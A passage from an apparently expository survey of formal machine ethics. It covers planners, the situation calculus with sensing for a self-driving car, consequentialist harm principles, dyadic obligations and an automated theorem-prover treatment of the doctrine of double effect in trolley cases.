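| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability |
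|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and no stealing without compensation equal, Carla below | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Stealing wins here even when the rule against it has equal rank, probably because Hal seldom lives long enough to break the rule. If he has to survive two steps, each with probability 0.4, and avoid a 0.2 chance of arrest, he reaches the insulin with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, which is exactly the difference between the first and fourth rows. A rule against stealing therefore has less weight when the theft will probably fail, but a low chance of success is an odd reason to permit an attempt.

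Kolker and colleagues interpret the last row as showing that compensation makes the theft more acceptable. But Carla's interests are also ranked lower in that row, and the same change reduced non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0 when there was no rule about stealing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the compensation.

The paper also extends the problem to agents with ordinary goals, costs and a budget. Without these, a program that managed a company's investments might keep donating to charity until the company was bankrupt. The planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget, finds those with the lowest non-acceptability among the rest, and picks the cheapest of these.

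The agent always knows which state it is in. Hal cannot predict whether he will survive, but he isn't missing any fact about the present. To plan for miners who may be in either shaft, a designer would have to make the rescuers' information part of the state.

The algorithm first uses a heuristic search to find the undominated policies, those that no other policy matches on every consideration and beats on at least one. It then compares the arguments for these policies. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, but the search still had to expand at least 243 of the combinations. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, because the program compares arguments from all of a policy's histories, and a policy can have exponentially many. With two possible outcomes at each of 20 steps,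 a single policy can have more than a million histories. They recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling the histories to make larger problems manageable.

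## A self-driving car that can look before it swerves

A planner that can choose to gather information needs a record of what the agent knows, updated as the plan runs. *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) represents this record in the situation calculus and applies it to a self-driving car scenario. A pedestrian is walking in front of the car, which cannot stop in time. The car can go straight on, which kills the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car does not know this. It can also use a sensing action to check the side road first.

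Anyone who knew all the facts and judged by the number of deaths would send the car straight on. The car doesn't know one of those facts, but unlike the rescuers at the mine, it can find out before it acts.

### Histories, fluents and axioms

The situation calculus goes back to work by John McCarthy in 1958. It has a constant S0 for an initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For example, do(left, do(look, S0)) is the history in which the car looks and then swerves. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, so it takes a situation as its last argument. A small version of the car's problem needs four:

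- AtFork(s): the car has not yet passed the fork.
- Ahead(p, s): person p is on the road ahead.
- Side(p, s): person p is on the side road.
- Dead(p, s): person p is dead.

A precondition axiom gives the situations in which an action is possible. The three actions here, straight, left and look, all have the same axiom, Poss(a, s) ↔ AtFork(s), so each is possible exactly when the car is at the fork.

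The effects go into successor state axioms, one for each fluent, in a form due to Raymond Reiter. A fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For deaths, this becomes:

Dead(p, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = straight ∧ Ahead(p, s)) ∨ (a = left ∧ Side(p, s)) ∨ Dead(p, s)

No action brings anyone back to life, so this axiom has no condition for making the fluent false. It also implies that looking kills nobody, so no separate axiom is needed for that. Otherwise the modeller would have to list every fact that each action does not change, which is known as the frame problem.

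### How looking removes candidates

To add knowledge, the formalism treats situations as possible worlds, an idea that *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) traces to Robert Moore. The accessibility relation K(s′, s) means that an agent in s thinks it might be in the candidate situation s′. As before, the agent knows whatever is true in all its candidates.

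Since K is itself a fluent, it needs a successor state axiom too. Scherl and Levesque supplied one in 1993, and Pagnucco and colleagues build on it. With a single sensing action, it amounts to:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ there is an s′ such that K(s′, s), Poss(a, s′), s″ = do(a, s′), and, if a = look, the side road is clear in s′ if and only if it is clear in s.

The agent updates each candidate by applying the action it has just performed. If that action was look, the agent drops every candidate in which looking would have given a different result.

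Suppose the car starts with two candidate situations. In S0, the actual one, two people are on the side road. In S1, the side road is empty. The pedestrian is ahead of the car in both.

| What the car does | Candidates afterwards | What it knows about the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | S0 and S1 | Nothing |
| Looks | do(look, S0) | It is occupied |
| Swerves without looking | do(left, S0) and do(left, S1) | Nothing |

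The last row is odd because a car that has just hit two people still doesn't know that anyone was there. Scherl and Levesque require each action to change either the world or the agent's knowledge, but not both, so a modeller who wants the car to notice the collision has to add another sensing action after the swerve.

The axiom also assumes a perfect sensor, since it compares each candidate with the actual situation. The designer must also include the actual situation among the candidates. If the car had mistakenly believed the side road was empty and started with S1 alone, looking would have removed its only candidate. With no candidates left, the car would count as knowing every statement, including contradictory ones.

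### Judging a plan by its outcome

Pagnucco and colleagues propose two consequentialist tests, both based on an action's known or expected consequences. One judges only the final outcome. A plan passes if it reaches the goal, the agent can carry it out, and its outcome is morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The designer provides the goal and a function that measures how good an outcome is. For the car, let the goal be to get past the fork, and let each death count as −1:

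| Plan | Side road empty (S1) | Two people there (S0) |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve without looking | 0 | −2 |
| Look, then go straight | −1 | −1 |
| Look, then swerve | 0 | −2 |
| Look, then swerve only if the road is clear | 0 | −1 |

Suppose first that plans are fixed sequences of actions, as in the first four rows, and that a plan fails only if the car knows of a better one. Before looking, the car does not know whether going straight or swerving is better, because the answer differs between its candidates. So both plans pass, including the one that will kill two people. After looking, the car knows that going straight is better, so only going straight passes.

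Having looked helps the car, but nothing in the first four rows gives it a reason to look. Looking changes only the fluent K, so adding it to a fixed sequence of actions doesn't change the number of deaths. The benefit appears only in the last row, where the car's next action depends on what it sees. The planner therefore has to search for branching plans, which makes planning harder.

The other test considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. Its verdict can differ if it counts what happens along the way. A car that mounts the pavement, sends people jumping aside and returns to the road may end in the same state as one that stayed in its lane. A test that judges only the final outcome cannot distinguish them unless the modeller adds a fluent that records the scare. At the fork, however, the only harm is death, which is permanent. If each death counts once, both tests rank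 the car's plans the same way, and the branching plan comes out best.

### Is looking obligatory or just better?

The branching plan is never worse than going straight or swerving blind. It is better than going straight if the side road is empty, and better than swerving blind if the side road is occupied. Under a dominance rule like Horty's, it is therefore the only optimal plan, so the car ought to look. But if a rule forbids a plan only when the car knows that another is strictly better, the car may still go straight without looking, because the side road might be occupied, in which case going straight does just as well.

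We can use probabilities to calculate how much looking helps. If two people are on the side road with probability q, the expected number of deaths is 1 for going straight, 2q for swerving without looking, and q for looking first. Looking therefore reduces expected deaths by the smaller of q and 1 − q, compared with the better choice without looking. This reduction is largest, at 1/2, when the car considers both candidates equally likely, and falls to zero as the car becomes certain.

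Without probabilities, the designer needs some other way to combine the candidates. Game theory has several:

| Rule | Go straight | Swerve blind | Look, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: average outcome | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wald: worst outcome | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Hurwicz: 80% worst outcome, 20% best | −1 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Savage: largest regret (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A plan's regret in a candidate is the difference between what it achieves there and the best any plan could achieve there. Looking first is the best plan under three of the rules and ties with going straight under Wald's. The group behind the car example has since added four game-theoretic strategies to its framework and compared them using axioms such as symmetry. It found that a strategy can be more volatile in one situation and more robust in another.

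The car is also moving while it looks. If the delay adds c expected deaths in both candidates, looking is still best under Laplace's rule as long as c is below 0.5. Under Wald's rule, any delay means the car ought not to look, since the worst outcome of looking becomes −1 − c instead of −1. So the formalism can make looking obligatory, but that depends on the designer's choice of rule and estimate of the delay, not just on how knowledge is represented.

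### Known duties come first

A designer who wants a firmer requirement can write it as a duty. In the deontological part of the framework, the agent must act in accord with the duties it knows it has. Pagnucco and colleagues integrate this with the consequentialist tests and give dutiful actions higher priority. The wording of the duty then matters a great deal. Here are three that a designer might try:

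| Duty | Go straight | Swerve blind | Look, then swerve only if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing you know will kill someone | Breach | Complies | Complies only if the road is clear |
| Do not swerve unless you know the side road is clear | Complies | Breach | Complies |
| Find out whether the side road is clear before passing the fork | Breach | Breach | Complies |

Swerving without looking is the only plan certain to comply with the first duty, and it kills two people. The car knows that going straight will kill someone, but it does not know that swerving will. If it looks first and finds the side road occupied, it will know that both options are deadly and can no longer comply. The case resembles Uma's unanswered doorbell, except that here the duty favours the ignorant choice.

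The second duty requires knowledge before the dangerous action, which rules out swerving without looking. It still allows the car to go straight without looking, so the car makes the final choice using the consequentialist test. Only the third duty requires the car to look in every case, much like the hospital's duty to know how Mary is.

Duties have priority here but do not rule out any plan, so they never leave the car without one. If a car under the first duty has already looked and seen the two people, it can fall back on counting deaths and go straight.

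### Running the theory as a program

Pagnucco and colleagues implement their approach in answer set programming. A program is a set of rules, and a solver searches for answer sets, which are consistent collections of facts that the rules support. In 2002, Vladimir Lifschitz showed how to use answer set programming for planning, where each answer set describes one plan and its consequences.

The user specifies the initial epistemic state (for the car, this would be the list containing S0 and S1), then the preconditions and successor state axioms, and finally the goal and the goodness function. The solver can then try actions at each time step, work out their effects in every candidate, discard the plans that miss the goal and look for the one with the highest goodness. This encoding is meant to be standard for a class of ethical scenarios, and the paper applies it to a social robot as well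 as to driving.

*Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2020) is a precursor to this implementation, without the emphasis on knowledge. It encodes consequentialist and deontological ethics for driving and social robot scenarios. In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a program may conclude that swerving is permissible because it has no rule against it, and withdraw that conclusion when someone adds one. The paper reports that the two frameworks lead to "appropriately different" outputs. This is weak evidence that the rules capture the ethical principles, because the people who judged the outputs also wrote the rules.

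### Testing the principles themselves

Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, address this weakness. They treat an ethical principle as a function that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. All the plans it receives are executable and reach a goal that is itself acceptable. Five principles decide which of them are permissible:

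- Utilitarianism permits the plans whose final state has the highest goodness.
- Hedonism permits any plan whose final state is better than the initial one.
- No New Harm forbids a plan that brings about a harm, unless every plan ends with that harm.
- Remove Harm forbids a plan that leaves an existing harm in place, under the same exception.
- Harm Avoidance forbids a plan that ends with any harm, new or old, again under the same exception.

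They illustrate these with a robot in a burning office building. It can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire, call the fire department, or do several of these in some order. Employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the building suffers more damage the longer the fire burns. The three harm principles permit the following:

| What counts as harm | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
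|---|---|---|---|
| Injured employees | Plans that evacuate first | All plans | Plans that evacuate first |
| The fire | All plans | Plans that extinguish first | Plans that extinguish first |
| Both | Plans that evacuate first | Plans that extinguish first | None |

Nobody is hurt at the start, so Remove Harm has no injury to remove. In the last row, each harm can be avoided, but no plan avoids both. Harm Avoidance applies to each harm separately, so no plan can satisfy it.

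Utilitarianism always permits at least one plan, but some ways of scoring plans can give awkward results. When Limarga and colleagues add a penalty for injuries to a reward for extinguishing the fire, their function permits extinguishing first as well as evacuating first. The function treats burns and structural damage as interchangeable. Scoring safety first and using the fire only to choose among the safest plans leaves two plans, both of which evacuate and then extinguish. Hedonism permits no plan under any of these scores. That makes sense when only injuries count, since no outcome is safer than one where nobody is hurt. It is surprising when extinguishing the fire also earns a reward, because a building with the fire out and nobody hurt seems better than one that is still burning.

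The authors then check the principles against 15 properties. Eight come from ethics, and they adapted the other seven from social choice theory, which studies how voting rules and other procedures select from a set of options. All five principles have Consequential Equivalence, meaning that two plans with the same final state have the same status. The properties that separate them are:

| Property | What it requires | Principles that have it |
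|---|---|---|
| Maximal Welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan at least as good | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Independence | A plan's status does not depend on the alternatives | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | Permissible plans improve on the initial state | Hedonism |
| Positive Responsibility | Only newly true facts affect a plan's status | No New Harm |
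| Negative Responsibility | Only facts that stay true affect a plan's status | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan whose harms are all among the first plan's | The three harm principles |
| Consistency Preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans makes no other plan permissible | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |

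The paper's table shows the other five social choice properties (Iteration, Cut, Chernoff, Sen and Arrow) holding for all the principles. The theorem it summarises does not include these five, or Aizerman, for Hedonism. The table is right, because Hedonism compares each plan only with the initial state, so adding or removing other plans never changes whether a plan is permissible.

No New Harm has Positive Responsibility if each harm is a single fact, but its entry needs to state that restriction because the definition allows any sentence to count as a harm. Suppose the harm is "the gas is on and a flame is lit", and the gas is already on. One plan lights a flame, and another turns off the gas and then lights a flame. In both plans, the lit flame is the only fact that becomes true, yet No New Harm forbids only the first plan.

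Because Aizerman fails, a planner that misses some plans can permit one it should have forbidden. With both harms counted, Harm Avoidance forbids every plan for the burning building. But if the planner fails to find the plans that start with evacuation, every remaining plan ends with injured employees. A harm counts as unavoidable when every plan on the list has it, so the injuries become unavoidable and extinguishing the fire first becomes permissible.

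The harm principles are just as sensitive to how the modeller describes the harm at the fork. If each of the three people's deaths is a separate harm, each is avoidable, and Harm Avoidance forbids both going straight and swerving. If the harm is "someone is dead", it is unavoidable, and the principle permits both, although one kills twice as many people as the other. Limarga and colleagues leave degrees of harm to future work. They also leave out uncertainty, so their principles, like those for classical planning, assume full information and do not capture the value of looking first.

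### Obligations that depend on what the agent is going to do

Duties at the fork often depend on what the car chooses to do. For example, if it is going to swerve, it ought to look first. Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, build their system around rules of this form. The rules apply to programs in GOLOG, a language that combines situation calculus actions into sequences, choices and tests. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ.

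Their main test is a puzzle known as the gentle murder. Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do so gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, so once Smith does murder Jones, the inheritance rule of standard deontic logic produces an obligation to murder him. Claßen and Delgrande avoid this by ranking actions:

1. They start with both rules. Smith can comply with both only by not murdering Jones, so not murdering him gets rank 0, the best.
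2. They keep the rules that apply only to someone who has already broken the full set. Here that is the rule about gentleness.
3. Smith can comply with the remaining rule by murdering gently, which gets rank 1.
4. No rules are left after that, so any other murder gets rank 2.

Murder is still wrong, but a gentle murder is less bad than a violent one. An obligation under a condition is a program that leads to all and only the best situations that the condition allows. This also avoids Ross's paradox, because "post the letter or burn it" leads to some situations that are not among the best. Under this definition, if treating Sam and calling an ambulance were equally good, Uma's obligation would be to do one or the other.

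The ranking has flaws of its own. For example, one rule might forbid eating with one's hands, while a more specific rule says that one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. The method correctly ranks eating pizza by hand above eating it with cutlery, but it also ranks both below not eating. The authors attribute this to the method they borrowed, which was designed for reasoning about what is normal.

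The car's duty would be a temporal rule that if it is committed to swerving, it ought to look immediately before. Among two-step sequences, those that end in a swerve without a look beforehand get rank 1, and all others get rank 0. This ranking captures the duty without requiring a car that is going straight to look. But looking, seeing two people and swerving anyway also gets rank 0. The rule requires the car to look but cannot require it to act on what it learns, because knowledge is outside the paper's scope.

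They can, however, compile such rules into an ordinary action theory. A numerical fluent, ideal, starts at 0 and grows with each bad action:

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

An existing planner can then minimise this number without a separate method for handling obligations. The number never goes down, so a later good deed can't make up for a murder.

### Duties as fluents, and deciding when to look

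Scherl and Levesque made knowledge a fluent that actions can change. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) does the same for obligation, using possible worlds as standard deontic logic does. It also extends regression, Reiter's method for reducing a question about the future to one about the initial situation. For example, to find out whether p is dead after the car swerves left, a program uses the successor state axiom to replace Dead(p, do(left, S0)) with Side(p, S0) ∨ Dead(p, S0). With the extension, a program can also use regression to find out what an agent will be obliged to do. A designer who combined this with K could write duties to know directly in the situation calculus, but would need one of the repairs for the bank guard, because obligations defined this way obey the inheritance rule.

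A duty to know does not specify when looking is worth the effort. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) discusses this informally for agents based on large language models, and argues that before acting, an agent should judge whether its evidence is sufficient for the decision. For example, an agent that sees only one face of a Rubik's Cube may reason perfectly about that face, but its next move depends on stickers it cannot see.

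The situation calculus can make this precise. The car's evidence is ready if some option is at least as good as every other in all its candidates. No option meets this condition when the candidates are S0 and S1, so the car has a reason to look. If it already knew that the side road held either one person or two, going straight would be at least as good as swerving in both candidates, and looking could not improve its choice. A duty to find out whenever the evidence is not ready would then let the car go straight at once, whereas a duty to find out how many people are there would make it take time to look even though it doesn't need the answer.

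## Intended harm and side effects in a theorem prover

A self-driving car has to hit either a person or a dog, and it hits the dog. A second car in the same situation, with the same options and values for outcomes, also hits the dog, but it has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. A rule based only on what the cars know, or on what their actions lead to, would judge both cars the same way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use this pair in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* to argue that a machine's intentions have to be represented separately. The doctrine permits the first car to hit the dog but not the second. Their system checks the doctrine with a theorem prover, a program that searches for a derivation of a formula from a set of axioms.

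### Operators with an agent and a time

Their language is the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, which, like the situation calculus, describes how events change fluents, but places events and fluents on a timeline of moments. The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at moment t, and happens(action(a, α), t) means that agent a performs an action of type α at t. An event can initiate or terminate a fluent.

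The calculus adds operators that each carry an agent and a time:

- K(a, t, φ), B(a, t, φ) and I(a, t, φ): at t, agent a knows, believes or intends φ. There is also an operator for desire.
- P(a, t, φ): a perceives φ.
- S(a, b, t, φ): a tells b that φ.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): at t, a has an obligation to bring about χ if φ is true.

The obligation operator takes a condition as a separate argument because standard deontic logic handles conditional duties badly. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) adapts a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm to surgery. Jones ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will. He doesn't operate. Standard deontic logic derives both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to.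 When the condition is a separate argument, only the one of the two conditional duties whose condition is true applies to him, so he ought not to tell the patient.

The printed grammar requires χ to be the performance or non-performance of an action. This restriction excludes "there ought to be a robbery", as the repair by Aucher and colleagues does, but it also excludes the hospital's duty to know. The trolley example needs a wider grammar because its obligation is that two people not be dead.

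Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define each operator through inference rules and reject possible worlds. None of the published rules implies that an agent knows when it does not know something, so a robot with a jammed sensor can be unaware of its own ignorance.

The prover, ShadowProver, must not substitute equal terms inside these operators. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If K were an ordinary predicate, the prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. ShadowProver avoids this by alternating between two steps. It first replaces each formula that begins with such an operator with a single meaningless symbol and calls an ordinary first-order prover. It then applies the special rules for the operators.

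### How a duty becomes an intention

These are the rules that matter most for an agent's choices:

- If a perceives φ, then a knows φ.
- If a knows φ, then a believes φ, and φ is true.
- If a tells b that φ, then b believes that a believes φ.
- If a believes φ, and a believes O(a, t, φ, χ), and O(a, t, φ, χ) is true, then a intends χ.

The last rule turns an obligation into an intention, but only if the agent has the obligation and believes that it does. An agent that is mistaken about its duties therefore does not acquire an intention this way.

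Uma's case shows how the rules work together. Suppose she ought to treat Sam if he is ill, and that she believes this. If she sees that he is ill, she knows it, so she believes it and intends to treat him. If Ann tells her instead, Uma believes only that Ann believes he is ill. She doesn't intend to treat him unless the modeller adds a premise that Ann is reliable. Pacuit and colleagues built that premise into their protocol, in which Ann could not lie.

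An agent can intend to do its duty and still give in to temptation. The group modelled this kind of weakness in 2014. Pacuit and colleagues ruled out this weakness in Uma's case.

The rules are less suited to an agent that changes its mind. As printed, they carry both knowledge and belief forward to all later moments. A doctor who believes that a patient has no allergy, and later learns that he has one, keeps both beliefs. Beliefs are also closed under logical consequence, so this contradiction leads her to believe every statement. The default obligations in the allergy case need some way to withdraw a belief.

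### The clauses of the doctrine

Let Γ be the background axioms and σ the situation. A function μ(f, t) gives the value of fluent f at moment t, and H is a horizon beyond which effects no longer count. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it is not. An action α by agent a at time t complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: α is not forbidden, Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
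- F2: the total value of the fluents that α initiates, minus the total value of those it terminates, is above a positive threshold γ. The sum runs over every moment from t + 1 to H.
- F3a: a intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds if all the other good effects are left out.
- F3b: a intends no bad effect, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad fluent f that α initiates and every moment y up to H. The same goes for ending something good.
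- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one.

(The paper prints a further negation sign before the O in F1. Read literally, that version would reject an action exactly when the axioms prove that it is not forbidden.)

F1 is about obligation, F3a and F3b are about intention, and F4 is about causal means. No clause mentions belief, which matters only indirectly because the agent's beliefs help determine what it intends. The informal version has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this condition out of the formal version because it needs counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to compute.

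F4 depends on a definition of means. To test whether an effect f is a means to a later effect g, the prover finds the people and objects named in f, removes every axiom that mentions them, and checks whether g still comes about. If it doesn't, f was a means to g. For example, a thrown stone breaks a window. Without the stone the window stays whole, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking it. (Here too the printed formula differs from the explanation, since it removes the axioms that should stay and keeps the others.)

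### Switching and pushing

The two cases come from a set of 19 trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues gave to many people in a study published in 2007. A trolley starts at position 0 on track 1 and moves one position per moment. P1 is at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the first case, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, where it will hit P3 at position 3. In the second, the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which kills him and stops the trolley. Each death has a value of −1 for as long as it lasts, and γ is 0.5.

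The prover handles the switch as follows:

1. The axioms include an obligation to keep P1 and P2 alive. The authors put it in by hand, since the people in the experiments were also told to save them.
2. The agent knows what situation it is in and believes that it has this obligation, so it intends that P1 and P2 not die.
3. Nothing in the axioms forbids switching, so F1 holds.
4. The intention in step 2 satisfies F3a. There is no proof that the agent intends P3's death, so F3b holds.
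5. Without the axioms about P3, the trolley still leaves track 1, and P1 and P2 still live. P3's death is not a means to saving them, and F4 holds.

That leaves F2. Nobody has died when the agent acts, so the deaths it prevents have to count as fluents that it terminates. If people die as soon as the trolley reaches them, the sums are:

| Horizon H | Dead if the agent does nothing | Dead after switching | Dead after pushing | F2 total for switching | F2 total for pushing |
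|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Switching passes F2 once the horizon H reaches moment 4, and pushing only once it reaches moment 6, so F2 can become easier to satisfy as H grows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, which is right for the clauses that test for something bad at any moment up to H, but not for F2 in this case.

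With a long enough horizon, pushing passes every clause except F4. Without the axioms about P3, nothing stops the trolley and it kills both people, so his death counts as a means. The prover therefore permits switching and rejects pushing, which agrees with most people's judgements. These are the running times:

| | Axioms | Simulation, no action | Simulation, with action | Means test (F4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
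| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s |

F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases combined. The problems are small, and two correct verdicts are weak evidence about other cases, especially since the authors call their definition of means a first cut that suffices for such scenarios. It is also unclear whether human judgements about human agents are the right target. The authors cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a person.

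The push also passes F3b, although the agent deliberately throws a man in front of a trolley. The agent's only derived intention is to save P1 and P2, and there is no rule for inferring that someone who intends an end also intends the chosen means. This matters for Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version covers her doctrine too. But if a designer drops F4 and relies on F3b, as her doctrine suggests, the prover will permit the push.

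### Removing a person to test a cause

The means test removes all the axioms about a person when it should remove only the harm. The authors note that the result is unintuitive when two effects involve the same object, as when someone hits a window with a bat. Such cases are common in medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous and then cures him. Removing the axioms about the patient leaves nobody to cure, so the nausea counts as a means to the cure and F4 forbids the drug. Yet the doctrine is standardly used to judge acts that both harm and benefit one patient, such as giving a painkiller with dangerous side effects.

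The test can also miss a harm that is a means. Suppose five people are on the track and an agent opens a trapdoor that drops two men side by side in front of the trolley. Either body alone would stop it, so the five would still be saved if one of the men were absent. The test therefore counts neither death as a means, and the agent may kill two people in a way that it could not kill one.

Lindner and colleagues raise this problem of combined causes for plans. In their harmless example, someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle, and an object in the room becomes visible. The object stays visible if the light from only one source is cancelled, so both must be cancelled to show that lighting the room was a means to seeing it. Their definition therefore requires testing the removal of an effect from each subset of the plan's actions, which makes the check much harder to compute.

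### Building an agent or checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for their formalisation. A designer can build a logic-based agent that acts only when the prover confirms that its action complies with the doctrine, or can add a layer that checks an existing system for compliance. That system could be a planner or a neural network, provided that it exposes its intentions and the prohibitions it is under.

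The first of these is hard to get. A system that only takes in data and outputs actions cannot be checked, and asking it what it intends means trusting it to answer honestly. The authors also say that intentions cannot always be worked out from values. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably won't.

A STRIPS-type planner comes closer to what the layer needs. Its goal is explicit and serves as its intention, and the designer can mark some actions as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the plan's structure to define means. An effect e1 is a means to e2 if e1 is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e2.

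This test is quick, but it flags too much in some plans and too little in others. If a robot breaks a lock to enter one room, fetches a parcel there, and then waters the plants in another, the test counts the broken lock as a means to watering the plants, because it is a precondition of entering the first room. Lindner and colleagues object that the test ignores that different actions can contribute to different parts of a goal and that several actions can jointly cause something.

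The word "later" causes a further problem if the footbridge case is modelled as two steps. Pushing the man puts a dead man on the track. The trolley's stop has that fact as its precondition and adds "the five are safe". The test misses this harm because it is a precondition of the action that produces the benefit, not of an earlier action. Allowing the action that requires the harm to be the same as the one that produces the benefit would fix this.

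### Waiting for a proof that may not exist

The group started with a less expressive language. In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello mechanised Horty's deontic stit logic so that robots would perform only actions they could prove permissible. Yuko Murakami had published axioms for this logic a year earlier, and she also showed that it is decidable.

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with two robots in an intensive care unit. The first could end one patient's life support to obtain organs for five others, and the second could delay another patient's expensive pain medication. Four ethical codes are available:

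| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | The first robot ends life support |
| O | The second robot does not delay the medication |
| J* | Everything in J, and the second robot delays the medication |
| O* | Everything in O, and the first robot does not end life support |

The program looks for a code from which it can prove the best outcome, where both patients get their treatment. Only O* qualifies, because O leaves the first robot free to end life support. The proof assumes that the robots always meet their strictest obligations. People supply both the codes and the ranking of outcomes. The proof is useful because it shows that a code leads to the outcome its overseers want, but it cannot show that this outcome is right.

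General rules require quantifiers, which this logic lacks. "No robot may injure a human", for example, applies to every robot, every human and every kind of injury. The 2017 calculus has quantifiers, but it is undecidable. If a formula of first-order logic follows from some axioms, a prover can eventually find the proof, but if it doesn't follow, the search may never end.

This is a problem for the doctrine because F1 and F3b hold only if there is no proof, and the prover may run forever looking for a prohibition on an innocent action. A time limit makes the program stop, but if the program treats running out of time as "no proof", it can permit a forbidden action whose prohibition took too long to derive. Refusing the action when time runs out is safer. The 2006 proposal was for a robot that cannot reach a verdict to suspend its action and consult its human overseers. This works better when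 there is time to wait, as there may be in a hospital, than in a trolley problem.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems and suggest storing common proof patterns for reuse. The calculus also lacks probabilities. The predicate for compliance with the doctrine lies outside the formal language, so the system can check whether an action complies, but an agent in it cannot know that another agent's action does.

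Some later papers extend the calculus to new problems. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) models the kind of reasoning that the omitted fifth clause requires, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) turns to virtue ethics. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) cites other 2019 work on self-sacrifice and on virtuous machines, and *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) draws on the double effect work. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola consider an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from other agents. The rule about telling leaves open how an agent should use such reports, since Uma still has to decide what to believe after hearing Ann.

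### The same doctrine in answer set programming

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, also use the event calculus but run it in answer set programming, as the model of the car at the fork does. They object to an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya in which the programmer labels each killing as intentional or unintentional beforehand, so the program repeats the programmer's moral judgement. Berreby and colleagues describe the world without moral terms and derive the verdict from causes.

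Their model includes both trolley options in one scenario. Five people stand on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. At time 0, the agent either switches the train to the side track or pushes the onlooker. Automatic events then move the train from section to section until it hits someone and stops.

An event causes the fluents it brings about, and a true fluent causes the events that need it as a precondition, if they occur. These links form chains. An event E1 prevents E2 if E1 breaks a chain that leads to E2, everything else that E2 requires is in place, and E2 does not happen. The rule that decides the push is then:

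An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event E1, and E1 prevents another undesirable event E2.

An event is undesirable if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as life. Pushing the onlooker onto section 2 causes a crash there at time 2, and this crash prevents the crash with the five people, so pushing is impermissible. Switching itself prevents the crash with the five. The crash it causes on the side track at time 4 kills one person but prevents nothing, so switching is permissible. The program's only answer set contains the switch.

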